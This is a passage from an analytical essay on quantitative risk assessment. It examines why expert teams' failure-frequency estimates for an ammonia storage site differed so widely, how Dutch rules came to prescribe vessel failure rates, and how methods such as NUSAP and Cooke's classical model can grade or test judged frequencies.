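| Event | First round, cpm | Highest ÷ lowest | With common facts, cpm | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
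| 10-inch pipe, rupture | 0.02–400 | 20,000 | 0.8–4.6 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank, rupture | 0.034–230 | 6,800 | 0.34–15 | 44 |
| Truck unloading arm, rupture or disconnection | 0.15–3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15–2,100 | 14,000 |
| Ship unloading arm, rupture or disconnection | 4.1–5,800 | 1,400 | 13–8,000 | 620 |
| Pressurised tank, rupture | 0.5–13 | 26 | 0.4–13 | 33 |
| Truck tank, rupture | 0.0015–0.23 | 150 | 0.0015–4.7 | 3,100 |
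| Ship tank, rupture | 0.23–57 | 250 | 0.23–57 | 250 |

Lauridsen and colleagues write that the common facts reduced the spread to a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck unloading arm. Their own figures show that the ship unloading arm, the ship tank and the truck tank were also exceptions.

### The 10-inch pipe

Five teams estimated a failure frequency for the 10-inch pipe, and the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Their break rates for the pipe itself differed much less, ranging from 0.088 to 0.2 cpm per metre.

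The assumptions that Lauridsen and colleagues list for each team make it possible to redo the sums. Team 4 assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and team 7 assumed 900 metres in use all year:

Team 4: 100 × 0.1 × (20 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 0.02 cpm

Team 7: 900 × 0.2 ≈ 180 cpm

Team 7 reported 170 cpm, which is close enough. The two results differ by a factor of about 8,000, the product of 9 for length, 438 for hours of use and only 2 for the failure rate. A plant engineer could have removed most of the difference by measuring the length and checking the hours of use in a logbook.

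Even the agreement on the failure rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the teams had looked up the same number. Three of the five used 0.1 cpm per metre, the Purple Book's value for wide pipes, and team 5 used 0.088, the COVO rate that the Purple Book rounded to 0.1. Both documents are on the project's list of data sources.

The highest figure, team 3's 400 cpm, came almost entirely from its estimate of how often something would strike the pipe. The team had assumed 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours of use from the start, which alone give less than 1 cpm. In the second round its figure fell to 4.6 cpm, although the common facts changed neither assumption. Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain the drop. The new figure is exactly five times what the generic rate gives for 10 metres, so team 3 had probably dropped its estimate of impacts and multiplied the generic rate by five to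 correct for vibration, corrosion and the like. If it had kept its 400 cpm, the spread between teams would have fallen to a factor of 500 instead of 6.

The second round also does not establish that the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year. Teams 1 and 4 had both assumed that it was almost never used. If team 4's figure of 20 hours was correct, the common assumption brought the five results closer together but made them all about 400 times too high.

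### The truck unloading arm

The common facts barely reduced the teams' disagreement about the truck unloading arm. Team 3 gave 3,700 cpm in the first round and 2,100 cpm in the second, while no other team's second-round figure exceeded 6 cpm.

Team 3 had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Generic data existed only for the first cause. The analysts had to guess the other three, and their guesses dominated the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result "exceptionally pessimistic" and note that without it the spread would have been within two orders of magnitude. (The other five figures differ by a factor of 40.)

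Being an outlier is not enough reason to drop team 3, because it was the team that had considered trucks driving off. If the generic rate covers only arms that break, the other teams left out three causes of the accident, and a guess at a real cause may be closer to the truth than omitting it. If the generic rate already includes these causes, team 3 counted them twice. Counting the teams on each side does not settle the question, because several teams relied on the same kind of source.

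At ten deliveries a year, team 3's figure means one accident in about 4,800 deliveries, and team 2's, the lowest, means one in 67 million. A depot foreman would probably have a view on which is more believable, and could discuss both numbers without knowing any risk analysis.

Among the lower figures, teams 1 and 2 both used a rate of 0.03 per million hours of use, the Purple Book's value for a road tanker's loading arm, but their second-round results were 2.4 and 0.15 cpm. The project had fixed the number of deliveries but not how long each one lasts. Team 1 assumed eight hours and team 2's result implies half an hour, which accounts for the whole factor of 16 between them.

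Teams 4 and 5 had assumed ten deliveries a year from the beginning, so the new facts should not have changed their estimates. Yet their estimates fell from 60 to 2.7 cpm and from 68 to 6 cpm. By then the teams had discussed each other's results at a workshop. They may have corrected mistakes or moved their estimates closer to those of other teams, and an outsider cannot tell which. Either way, the second-round estimates were not independent, and some of their agreement may come from the discussion.

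### Tanks

The spread for a pressurised tank was already modest, at a factor of 26, and rose slightly to 33. (The range stated in one of the project's tables gives 29 because it omits the lowest entry.) The teams disagreed about the failure rate itself, so no amount of information about the site would have removed the disagreement.

Four teams started from 0.5 cpm per tank, the Purple Book's rate for a sudden release. Team 5 used 6.5 cpm per tank, Technica's figure from the 1981 British survey, and so got 13 cpm for two tanks. All the other teams' estimates were between 0.4 and 1 cpm in the second round.

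The four teams that used 0.5 cpm had consulted the same line of handbooks, so the results don't amount to five independent judgements against one. The teams differed in much the same way as the national datasets do. One team used a counted rate for ordinary industrial vessels, while most of the others used a judged rate for good storage tanks.

The range for the truck tank, unusually, widened from a factor of 150 to one of 3,100 because of a single entry. Team 5 gave 0.0074 cpm in the first round and 4.7 cpm in the second, more than 600 times as much. Its first figure can be reconstructed as the same 6.5 cpm multiplied by 10 hours on site out of the 8,760 in a year. The common facts raised the time on site to 15 hours, which should have given about 0.011 cpm.

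If team 5 had reported 0.011 cpm, the spread would have narrowed to a factor of 80, which would fit the statement by Lauridsen and colleagues that only the truck unloading arm remained an exception. The most likely explanation is an error in the calculation or the table, though team 5 could have changed its method. The report's summary of results also includes the figure of 4.7 cpm and gives the ratio of 3,133 without comment. Anyone who cites that ratio as evidence of deep disagreement about truck tanks is probably citing an error. The probable error is still informative, since published risk assessments also contain errors and seldom have five other teams' results to compare them with.

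### Different numbers from one source

Lauridsen and colleagues marked the cases in which teams had taken different numbers from the same source. For the refrigerated tank, team 1 used 0.5 cpm, which was 50 times team 2's figure of 0.01 cpm. Team 1 had classified it as a tank with a protective outer shell, and team 2 as a full-containment tank. Both had seen the drawings, which showed a steel tank inside a concrete wall with nitrogen in the sealed space between them.

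Similarly, for the 4-inch pipe from the pressurised tank, the same two teams took 0.3 and 0.034 cpm per metre from one source. An analyst using a handbook must therefore still judge which entry the equipment belongs under, and if the table has finely divided categories, that decision can matter more than the choice of handbook.

The teams also defined the rupture of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the steel tank would vanish and all its contents would enter the air. Others assumed that the concrete wall would hold the liquid, so that ammonia could only evaporate through the damaged roof, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty in the final risk from one to five stars. They gave five stars only to the definition of the accident, and gave three or four to the failure frequencies of tanks and loading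 arms.

### What the teams agreed on

The six teams that gave numerical frequencies agreed much more on the order of events than on the frequencies themselves. In the first round, four of the six ranked the ship unloading arm highest, and the other two ranked a pipe highest. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that the rupture of a truck tank was the least likely event, but team 4 gave a still lower frequency for the 10-inch pipe.

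This agreement is useful because a manager with money to improve one part of the site could have taken almost any team's advice and started with the ship terminal or the pipework. An error that affects all of a team's figures equally doesn't change the order, which depends on large differences between kinds of equipment. But it can change whether a risk meets a legal limit of 1 cpm, because that depends on the values themselves.

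Team 6, which counted faults, produced nearly the opposite order. It placed the truck tank among the most likely events and the ship unloading arm among the least likely. Frequencies, despite their flaws, reflect how good each barrier is, but Team 6's method counts all barriers equally. An accident with one very reliable barrier therefore appears more likely than an accident with several poor ones.

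The disagreements also followed a pattern. In the first round, team 3 gave the highest frequency for 9 of the 11 events. If a planner had hired team 3, its high and low estimates would not have cancelled out over the whole site.

### The effect on planning distances

Five teams produced comparable risk contours, and Lauridsen and colleagues converted each into a circle of the same area.

| Result | Shortest | Longest |
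|---|---|---|
| Radius of the 10 cpm risk contour | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Radius of the 1 cpm risk contour | 820 m | 1,676 m |
| Distance at which a pressurised tank rupture could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| The same distance for a ship tank rupture | 65 m | 10,000 m |

The longest radius for 1 cpm, the Dutch limit for new housing, was only twice the shortest, a surprisingly small difference given that the teams' frequencies differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. The total risk adds up many accidents, so an extreme frequency for one accident matters only if that accident dominates the sum. An ammonia cloud also thins out with distance, however frequent such releases are. Even so, the largest zone without houses would have four times the area of the smallest, or 110 times if the limit were 10 cpm.

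The bottom two rows show the distances used under the French approach of the time, in which planners considered how far an accident could do harm but not how likely it was. For the pressurised tank, these distances differ by a factor of nearly 7, so the teams would still have disagreed widely without the doubtful frequencies. Team 5 gave this accident the highest frequency and the shortest distance, and such errors partly cancel in a risk calculation.

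For the ship tank, the teams did not know enough about what happens when cold liquid ammonia spills on water, and their estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Physicists can measure this share by spilling ammonia on water, but they have no equivalent experiment for the rupture rate of a sound tank.

### The earlier exercise with eleven teams

ASSURANCE was the second European attempt to have several teams assess the same plant. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), a paper written while the project was still running, describes an exercise from 1988 to 1990 in which 11 teams assessed an ammonia store. The final results differed very widely, but the organisers could not analyse the sources of the differences in enough detail. ASSURANCE therefore compared the teams after each stage and then repeated part of the work with the teams using the same facts.

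According to a project record on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one part of the older exercise called for Technica to analyse the site with its own software, SAFETI, once quickly with the standard settings and once in detail. The Dutch housing ministry was to make a quick run with the same software. Comparing the two quick runs isolates the effect of the team, and comparing Technica's two runs isolates the effect of the method. ASSURANCE had no such comparisons, because its teams differed in method, data and judgement all at once. Lauridsen and colleagues concede that they could not give different models identical inputs, because the models did not contain the same events.

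Lauridsen and colleagues describe an older benchmark on the reliability of technical systems in which individual teams stated error ranges significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. Each team had allowed for uncertainty within its own approach, but not for the possibility that another competent team would approach the problem differently.

### The Dutch benchmark

A Dutch benchmark produced much closer agreement. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five combinations of method and software available in the Netherlands. The participants analysed an imaginary plant at a randomly chosen location, with flammable and toxic substances, vessels and pipes. All of them were asked to follow the "coloured books" of official guidance, including the Purple Book, which Ale had co-written.

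The results were largely within one order of magnitude, which Ale and colleagues regarded as a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. For events that the coloured books covered, the participants differed little in either frequencies or consequences. They differed more where there was less guidance, which suggests that the guidance produced much of the agreement.

Every participant nevertheless departed from the guidance in at least one place. Some had software that could not follow it, some found an instruction impractical, and some objected to it on principle. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures in real assessments. They thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law made the guidance compulsory, which it later did.

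The comparison with ASSURANCE is not quite fair to the ASSURANCE teams. The Dutch participants assessed an imaginary plant, defined entirely by its description, so they had fewer facts to get wrong. They also worked within one national tradition, while the ASSURANCE teams came from six countries with different rules. Still, the difference in the results is roughly what one would expect if a shared rulebook matters more than shared knowledge of how often equipment fails.

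### Agreement without accuracy

These experiments measure reproducibility, the extent to which different analysts get the same result for the same plant, and not accuracy. Teams that all make the same error can agree on a wrong result.

For failure frequencies, the distinction can be written as a small equation. Let λ be the true frequency and xᵢ the estimate of team i. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is

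log xᵢ = log λ + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all teams share and eᵢ is team i's own error. A benchmark compares two teams, i and j:

log xᵢ − log xⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ

The expression no longer contains λ or b. If every team takes its rate from a handbook that is ten times too low, each result is ten times too low and comparing the results does not reveal the error. A rulebook reduces each team's own errors by giving everyone the same rates, pipe lengths and definitions. Whether it also reduces the shared error depends on how good those entries are, which the benchmark does not examine.

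In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, Lauridsen and colleagues draw on ASSURANCE to call for standardised approaches and common sources of failure rates in Europe, so that different analysts reach similar results. Common sources would achieve that, but they would not show whether the results were accurate. All six teams would have used the same rate for a pressurised tank, which could have been either 0.5 or 6.5 cpm, and the project had no evidence about which was better.

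Reproducible results would still be worth having even if the prescribed rates were badly wrong. It is unfair if one company may expand and its neighbour may not because they hired different consultants, and companies that can shop around for a consultant will tend to find one who gives a low risk estimate. A common method also lets authorities compare two designs for the same site, since an error that affects both equally does not change which is ranked safer.

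If the highest estimate is R times the lowest, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true value is. For the truck unloading arm, √14,000 is about 118, so at least one professional team was wrong by a factor of more than 100. For the pressurised tank, the corresponding factor is about 6. Close agreement does not set a maximum on the error, because all the teams could be wrong by a similar factor.

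None of these exercises could check a team's figure against the true rate, because nobody knew it. The Dutch plant was imaginary, so it would never even have an accident record from which to estimate one. In a third European exercise, teams from national authorities reviewed an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*). This can show whether inspectors notice the same weaknesses, but without a known true rate, they could all approve a wrong one.

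Some of the disputed estimates would be fairly easy to test. If team 3 was right about the truck unloading arm, 100,000 deliveries would produce about 21 accidents, whereas team 2's estimate implies there would almost certainly be none. Tank depots handle deliveries all the time, so a few companies that record accidents honestly could settle this disagreement, the widest in the second round. The gap between 0.5 and 6.5 cpm for a pressurised tank is much smaller, but telling those two rates apart would take at least hundreds of thousands of vessel-years.

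## How judged figures gained official authority

Dutch law prescribes the failure rate for a pressurised tank, so an analyst does not have to choose between 0.5 and 6.5 cpm. It also prescribes the software that turns this rate into a contour on the map. Yet the rate began as one team's choice from a range of 0.63 to 46 cpm, and no failure record since then has been large enough to confirm it.

COVO gave its figure of 1 cpm with bounds. Later manuals left the bounds out, because a table of defaults has room for only one number per event and comparison with the legal limit requires a single result. Each handbook then cited the one before it, so someone who looked up the source of the figure found an official publication. That looks like better support than an engineer's estimate, even if the publication is based on nothing else.

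### The forgotten conditions

The Purple Book's vessel rate also came with a warning that it excludes failures from corrosion, fatigue from vibration, operating errors and external impacts. In *The case of 10-6 and other alternative opinions*, Ale notes that the COVO study carried the same warning and that people usually forget it.

Analysts can easily overlook the warning, because it is in the text and they copy the number from the table. Overlooking it can matter a great deal, because the same book adds 10 cpm for a vessel exposed to operating errors or impacts. According to Ale, HSE stays at 2 cpm because it does not accept that a company can meet the conditions for 1 cpm. If HSE is right, no company has a vessel that meets the conditions for the Dutch default.

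The current Dutch rules no longer list the four causes. RIVM explains in the official notes to those rules, *Rekenvoorschrift omgevingsveiligheid Toelichting* (2025), that a standard QRA adds no extra frequencies for these causes. RIVM therefore changed the condition to match practice, replacing the list with a more general assumption that the company has taken sufficient precautions against all foreseen failure mechanisms.

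The new wording has some merit because it is closer to how analysts use the rate, and a condition that everyone ignores protects nobody. But taking precautions against a cause is weaker than excluding it. Suppose a vessel is exposed to the causes for which the Purple Book adds 10 cpm. Precautions that prevent nine in ten of those failures still leave 1 cpm, which doubles the default. To keep the total below 1.1 cpm, they would have to prevent more than 99 in 100. These results are only a rough guide, since the 10 cpm is itself a round judgement.

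### From guideline to regulation

The Purple Book began as guidance, and the Dutch benchmark found that consultants who had it on their desks still reached different results. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the scope and limits of the official method, gives the dates of what followed. The government put the choice of a single program out to tender in 2005 and signed a contract with Det Norske Veritas in 2006. In 2008 a regulation prescribed the program, Safeti-NL, together with the Bevi manual. (Bevi is the Dutch abbreviation for the decree that set the housing limit.)

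Under that system, the analyst took the accidents and their frequencies from the manual, entered them in Safeti-NL and sent the report with its input files to the local authority. The authority had to approve the QRA before it could permit the activity.

According to RIVM, this standardisation was meant to reduce the differences between analysts and to move the argument about whether the method is correct from individual permit applications to the central level. The second purpose explains much of the authority that the numbers now have. A municipality has to use the prescribed value, so neither a resident who thinks 1 cpm is too low for a nearby tank nor a company that thinks it is too high gains much by telling the municipality.

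Since 2024, the Environment and Planning Act (Omgevingswet) has governed these calculations. The regulation under it designates particular versions of the Safeti-NL software and of the Rekenvoorschrift omgevingsveiligheid, which succeeded the Bevi manual. Where the rules do not fully cover a situation, the analyst must choose and give reasons. But RIVM states that the legislation does not allow analysts to depart from prescribed inputs such as failure frequencies, or to use other software.

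According to Uijt de Haag and colleagues, the older system allowed an alternative to the required software model only if the difference mattered for the planning decision, the alternative was demonstrably better for the case, its results were documented and reproducible, and competitors could use it too. Two requests arrived in five years, one of which lacked the necessary information. The other proposed a new model for burning jets at a natural gas plant, which gave shorter flames and a smaller contour, and RIVM found it acceptable if others could use it. The present rules are stricter, though the exception was rarely used.

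Once prescribed, numbers of very different quality had the same legal force. The societal risk calculation assigns people indoors a 0.025 chance of dying if a gas explosion exposes them to an overpressure between 0.1 and 0.3 bar. Uijt de Haag and Ale noted in 1999 that nobody knew where this factor came from. RIVM repeated this in 2025 but kept the factor. The method also assumes that a release lasts at most 30 minutes because somebody will have closed a valve or covered the pool by then. RIVM is still investigating the basis for this assumption.

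### Why officials want a rule

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to justify its dams and levees while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its figures. This pressure pushed the Corps towards uniform rules for weighing costs and benefits. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but their position was secure, so they could keep more discretion.

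Much of the Dutch history fits this. Before 2008, an official who refused permission for houses might have to defend one consultant's risk contour against another's, but afterwards he could point to a regulation. The quality of the evidence for a failure frequency hardly matters for this defence, as long as nobody can accuse the official of choosing the frequency himself.

Porter's account fits some other cases less well. HSE lets its inspectors choose between 2 and 6 cpm. This may be because people trust the inspectors more, or only because HSE advises on planning and leaves the decision to local authorities. The Dutch rules have also become less numerical in at least one place. Under the Bevi manual, analysts had to include aircraft crashes if these added more than 10% to the standard frequency of catastrophic failure. RIVM replaced the 10% with the word "significant" so that the authority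 could judge each case.

### Five years of the prescribed method

RIVM staff wrote the 2013 evaluation, and their institute maintains the method, so their criticisms probably deserve more weight than their praise. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that users rated the method very highly for transparency and that authorities and analysts argued less. Inspectors could open the input files. The data in a report sometimes differed from the data in the files, often because of a copying error.

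Making the method easy to obtain led to Dutch reports of widely varying quality. Any organisation could get a licence once one employee had taken a four-day course, and by 2010 about 190 had one. Together they produced around 250 QRAs a year, little more than one each. Flanders, by contrast, had 23 recognised experts in 12 companies. RIVM's helpdesk spent over 500 hours a year on questions about the method. Some analysts treated the calculation as a form to fill in and left out the material that would flow from connected pipes, although the software could model it. Fixed frequencies therefore did not prevent differences elsewhere in the calculation.

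Uijt de Haag and colleagues admit that past choices in the method were not always conservative. When RIVM derives a new frequency, it now reports the 50% and 95% bounds and uses the 95% bound where possible, a standard that COVO's vessel rate would be unlikely to meet.

### Whom a correction hurts

In his history of the Dutch frequencies, Pasman points out that changing any value harms someone who relied on the old one. If the vessel failure rate goes up, existing houses may end up inside the risk contour and the company may have to pay for safety measures. If it goes down, a municipality learns that it refused houses it could have allowed.

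Putting the method into law made this problem worse. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warned that each software update needed a change in legislation and a survey of the planning consequences, and that the costs might keep new knowledge out. The prescribed version was already falling behind, and the government replaced it in 2020, seven years after that warning. By then RIVM had examined 149 situations. Staatscourant (2020), the government gazette, reports that the area with building restrictions shrank in two out of three of them and grew in the others.

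According to RIVM, the ministry still does not prescribe some new findings immediately, or at all, because they could affect planning and put existing buildings in breach of the limit. An up-to-date version of the method can therefore exist beside the prescribed one, and RIVM advises people to take the latest findings into account. An official may then have two distances for one tank, the legal one and the one the government's experts consider better.

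The latest update changed the software and the calculation rules. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoofdlijnenverslag van de internetconsultatie* summarises the ten responses to the draft in 2024, six of them from business. One respondent wanted to postpone the change until there had been more research, and another thought a study of 59 companies was too small. A private citizen suspected that the smaller contours for hydrogen pipelines served business interests. In the study, the contour grew at 19 companies, and one vulnerable building came to lie inside it. A second building would fall inside if the final version enlarged the areas by another 10%.

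The ministry went ahead on 1 January 2025 but exempted applications already under way. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat van 10 december 2024* (2024) similarly allows operators of certain pipelines to keep their old calculations as long as they change nothing.

A new failure frequency could be introduced in the same way. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat says that companies normally make a new QRA only when their operations change, although the most hazardous sites must update their safety reports periodically. The harm that Pasman describes would then be spread over many years. It would still be larger than in 2025 if the vessel rate rose tenfold, since that increase doubled the distance for the ammonia tank in RIVM's example. But the harm from a correction doesn't affect whether the old value is right, and if the rate is too low,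 the people beside the tank already face the higher risk.

Failure frequencies are sometimes revised. RIVM updated the accidents and failure frequencies for chemical warehouses in 2025, according to Uijt de Haag in RIVM's *Praktijkgroep instrumenten omgevingsveiligheid* (2026), the minutes of a meeting with users of the method.

### The case for fixed values

Equal treatment is the best-supported argument for prescribing failure rates, because the experiments with several teams give an idea of what happens without a rule. Prescribed rates do not make treatment fully equal, since the quality of the reports still varies, but they remove the largest source of arbitrary differences when a result depends on the vessel failure rate.

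Permits also become more predictable. A company can calculate its risk contour before it buys the land, and a municipality can do the same before it draws a housing plan. For simple cases in the system that Uijt de Haag and colleagues evaluated, officials read the distance around an LPG filling station or a small ammonia refrigeration plant from a table. This saves everyone work, but people who use the table no longer see the frequency behind the distance.

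Fixed values leave analysts less room to choose convenient inputs. Such choices are enough of a danger that *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) lists results that exactly meet an external target among the common flaws in QRA. A prescribed frequency removes the easiest way to reach such a target but leaves some others, such as classifying a vessel as storage instead of process equipment.

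The last argument is that wrong numbers can still be used to rank risks correctly, as when two designs use the same kind of tank. This argument fails when different kinds of equipment have different errors. For example, a site might have one storage vessel estimated to fail at 1 cpm and one short pipe estimated to rupture at 3 cpm, with both accidents doing similar harm. The owner would improve the pipe first, but if the vessel's true rate is 6.5 cpm, the vessel should have come first.

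### The case against them

A fixed value is the same for a carefully run plant and a careless one. Suppose that half of all storage vessels rupture at 0.2 cpm and the other half at 1.8. A default of 1 cpm would be right on average for the whole country, but it would understate the risk near the worse vessels by almost half and overstate it fivefold near the better ones. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that users saw the lack of credit for preventive measures as an important drawback, especially where houses were too close and a company offered such measures as the solution.

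Defenders of the fixed value can answer that those are the cases in which a company has the most reason to exaggerate. No inspector could check a claim that good management had cut the rupture rate by a factor of ten, because a site's own record is far too short. This answer is convincing for management, which is hard to measure and can deteriorate after the permit is granted, but less so for visible physical measures such as burying a tank. The rules can state the credit for such measures in advance, as the Dutch rules do for natural gas pipelines, where RIVM specifies when analysts may apply reduction factors.

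The more serious objection is that passing the limit may depend entirely on which failure frequency is used. Rae and colleagues' test is that the error in the estimate must be smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. A house with a calculated risk of 0.3 cpm passes the Dutch limit of 1 cpm. It would still pass if the true frequency were three times the one used, but not if it were four times. British, Dutch and Flemish rates for losing a vessel's contents differ by almost a factor of ten, so the gap is too small. A planner who wanted protection against a tenfold error would have to allow houses only where the calculated risk is below 0.1 cpm.

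Other parts of the calculation are cautious, which may offset a failure frequency that is too low for one substance but not for another, and nobody designed the errors to cancel. The method assumes a person who stands outdoors all day and all year, and whose clothing gives no protection against heat, whereas an average resident spends about 90% of the time indoors. If walls gave complete protection, assuming that the person is always outdoors would overstate the resident's risk tenfold and could cancel a frequency that was ten times too low. But walls do not give complete protection, and RIVM acknowledges that for gas cloud explosions the method puts the chance of dying higher indoors than outdoors, because buildings collapse.

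Some of the original caution has also been lost. Dutch policy in the 1980s set a limit of 1 cpm for each activity and 10 cpm for all activities together. Officials assumed that nobody would live near more than ten sources of risk, so they tested only the limit for each activity, and later legislation contains only that limit.

The better reply is that the risk contour is a planning convention. RIVM describes the method as suitable for setting zoning distances in a uniform way, and says that science cannot justify several of its starting points because they are policy choices. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour can be justified without proof that 51 is dangerous, and a rule about distances from tanks may not need an exact rupture rate either. This defence is reasonable, but officials who use it should stop telling residents that their yearly chance of being killed is below one in a million,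 because that is true only if the failure frequencies are roughly right.

### How little anyone has tested

Rae and colleagues looked for evidence that QRA works and found very little. They reject as false the claim that it estimates total risk accurately enough to base decisions on. They consider the claim that it improves safety more than similar methods without numbers neither proven nor refuted. They find the claim that it is of some use plausible, but too weak to justify such an expensive technique. They still think that QRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems.

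Rae and colleagues argue against the accuracy of risk estimates by citing benchmark exercises in which teams' results differed by as much as six orders of magnitude. A method that gives different people very different answers cannot be accurate. The argument is sound, but it does not apply directly to the Dutch system. Rae and colleagues describe the teams as working from common data, but the ASSURANCE teams chose their own failure rates, and the Dutch system removes that source of disagreement by prescribing the rates. Agreement between teams using the Dutch method would not prove it accurate, as Rae and colleagues would accept.

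They also report that Apostolakis defended QRA in 2004, arguing that putting numbers on risks helps engineers to set priorities, lets different disciplines combine what they know, improves communication and reveals where knowledge is missing. He deliberately did not defend the total, which is the figure that Dutch planning officials compare with the limit. His defence therefore supports the use of QRA by a plant's engineers much more than its use by planners. It is also somewhat weaker when the frequency is prescribed, because an analyst cannot tell from a single fixed value where more research is needed.

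In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers consider it virtually impossible to validate the risk of rare disasters by experiment. They recommend testing what can be tested, such as the models for gas clouds and fires, having independent experts review the rest, and keeping the analyst strictly separate from the decision-makers. These steps don't guarantee a valid assessment. Pasman and Rogers cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 techniques for measuring how much confidence a safety argument deserves, which found that each technique gave an implausible answer in at least one case.

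Reviewing a single plant's QRA does little to test a prescribed frequency. The reviewer can check that the analyst copied the right number, but the report doesn't have to explain where the number came from, because citing the official rules is enough. Prescribed frequencies have to be reviewed centrally, before they enter the rules.

RIVM has started such a review for loading and unloading. Spouge, who also analysed the British offshore leaks, has built a large model of how often these operations fail. In March 2025 RIVM said it wanted to try the model on a concrete case to examine its basis critically. Delivery records could later be used to correct such a model, but a new value for the rupture of a storage vessel would again have to come largely from specialists' judgement.

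## Methods for stating and testing a judged frequency

If specialists have to set the next rupture rate for storage vessels, they can still do it in a way that outsiders can check. The regulator could publish a statement of the number's quality beside it, test the specialists on questions with known answers, or start from their opinion and correct it with failure records.

### Stating the quality of a number

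In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. *Towards a Synthesis*, a paper on using the notation in environmental studies, argues that calculating the uncertainty of a model's inputs only partly shows how uncertain the model is.

The uncertainty guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes assessment as experts' opinion of how reliable the number is, and pedigree as a systematic evaluation of how people produced it. Scorers usually rate pedigree on several criteria, each from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). The table applies this scheme to the Purple Book's failure frequency for a storage vessel. The scores are one possible reading of the number's history, and a critic could reasonably change any of them by a point.

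| Element | Entry for the storage vessel |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 1 |
| Unit | Losses of the whole contents, at once or in ten minutes, per million vessel-years, excluding corrosion, vibration fatigue, operating errors and external impact |
| Spread | 0.63 to 46 (COVO) |
| Assessment | Low reliability; an error of a factor of ten is possible |
| Pedigree: fit of the data | 1 of 4. Mostly steam equipment, used for storage tanks |
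| Pedigree: amount of data | 1 of 4. Seven failures, of which two were kept |
| Pedigree: method | 0 of 4. A division by ten that nobody explained |
| Pedigree: independent check | 2 of 4. The record of large LPG tanks agrees, if one accepts its vessel-years |

The unit row would be the most useful in practice, because anyone who copied the entry would copy the excluded causes with it. The pedigree rows add information missing from the spread. COVO's range looks like a statistical result, but the unexplained division affected it too. The Rotterdam count of ship spills would score much higher than COVO's estimate on fit and method.

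*Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) tests NUSAP in four case studies and finds it useful for a model's assumptions as well as its inputs. It uses a diagram that plots the strength of each input's pedigree against the input's influence on the result. For a house beside a tank, the vessel rate would fall in the worst corner of the diagram, because its pedigree is weak and the calculated risk is proportional to it.

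Adding up NUSAP scores can mislead, since a total of 4 out of 16 could also describe a figure with perfectly fitting data and nothing else in its favour. The scores are themselves judgements, and a planner cannot decide from them whether to allow the house. PBL fairly describes pedigree as exploring the "border with ignorance", since it shows where the knowledge is weak but not how far the number is from the truth.

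### Cooke's classical model

Ale complained that nobody had evaluated how good the experts behind the vessel rate were. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to do this, which he called the classical model because it resembles a classical statistical test. It is the best-known form of structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for eliciting and combining experts' estimates.

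Each expert answers questions about the unknown quantities under study. They also answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every quantity, the expert gives three values, which they judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

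The analyst then counts the share of true answers in each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures how far these shares are from the stated probabilities:

I(s, p) = Σₖ sₖ × ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

This is zero when they match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right and the N seed questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance:

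calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

| True answers in each interval, ten questions | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 |

Ten questions cannot produce the exact shares, so 0.83 is the highest possible score. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into differences between good scores. They construct two experts whose answers are identical, except that one has four middle values exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. The expert in the fourth row of the table, by contrast, was overconfident, because six of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

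An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving enormous ranges. The model therefore also rewards narrow ones:

information = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ × ln(pₖ ÷ rᵢₖ)

Here rᵢₖ is the share of the whole plausible range for question i that falls in the expert's interval k. The plausible range spans all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. For failure rates that differ by many powers of ten, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale. If the range on that scale runs from 0.01 to 100 cpm, an expert who answers 0.1, 1 and 10 scores 0.37, and one who answers 0.5, 1 and 2 scores 1.40.

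The weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a threshold α

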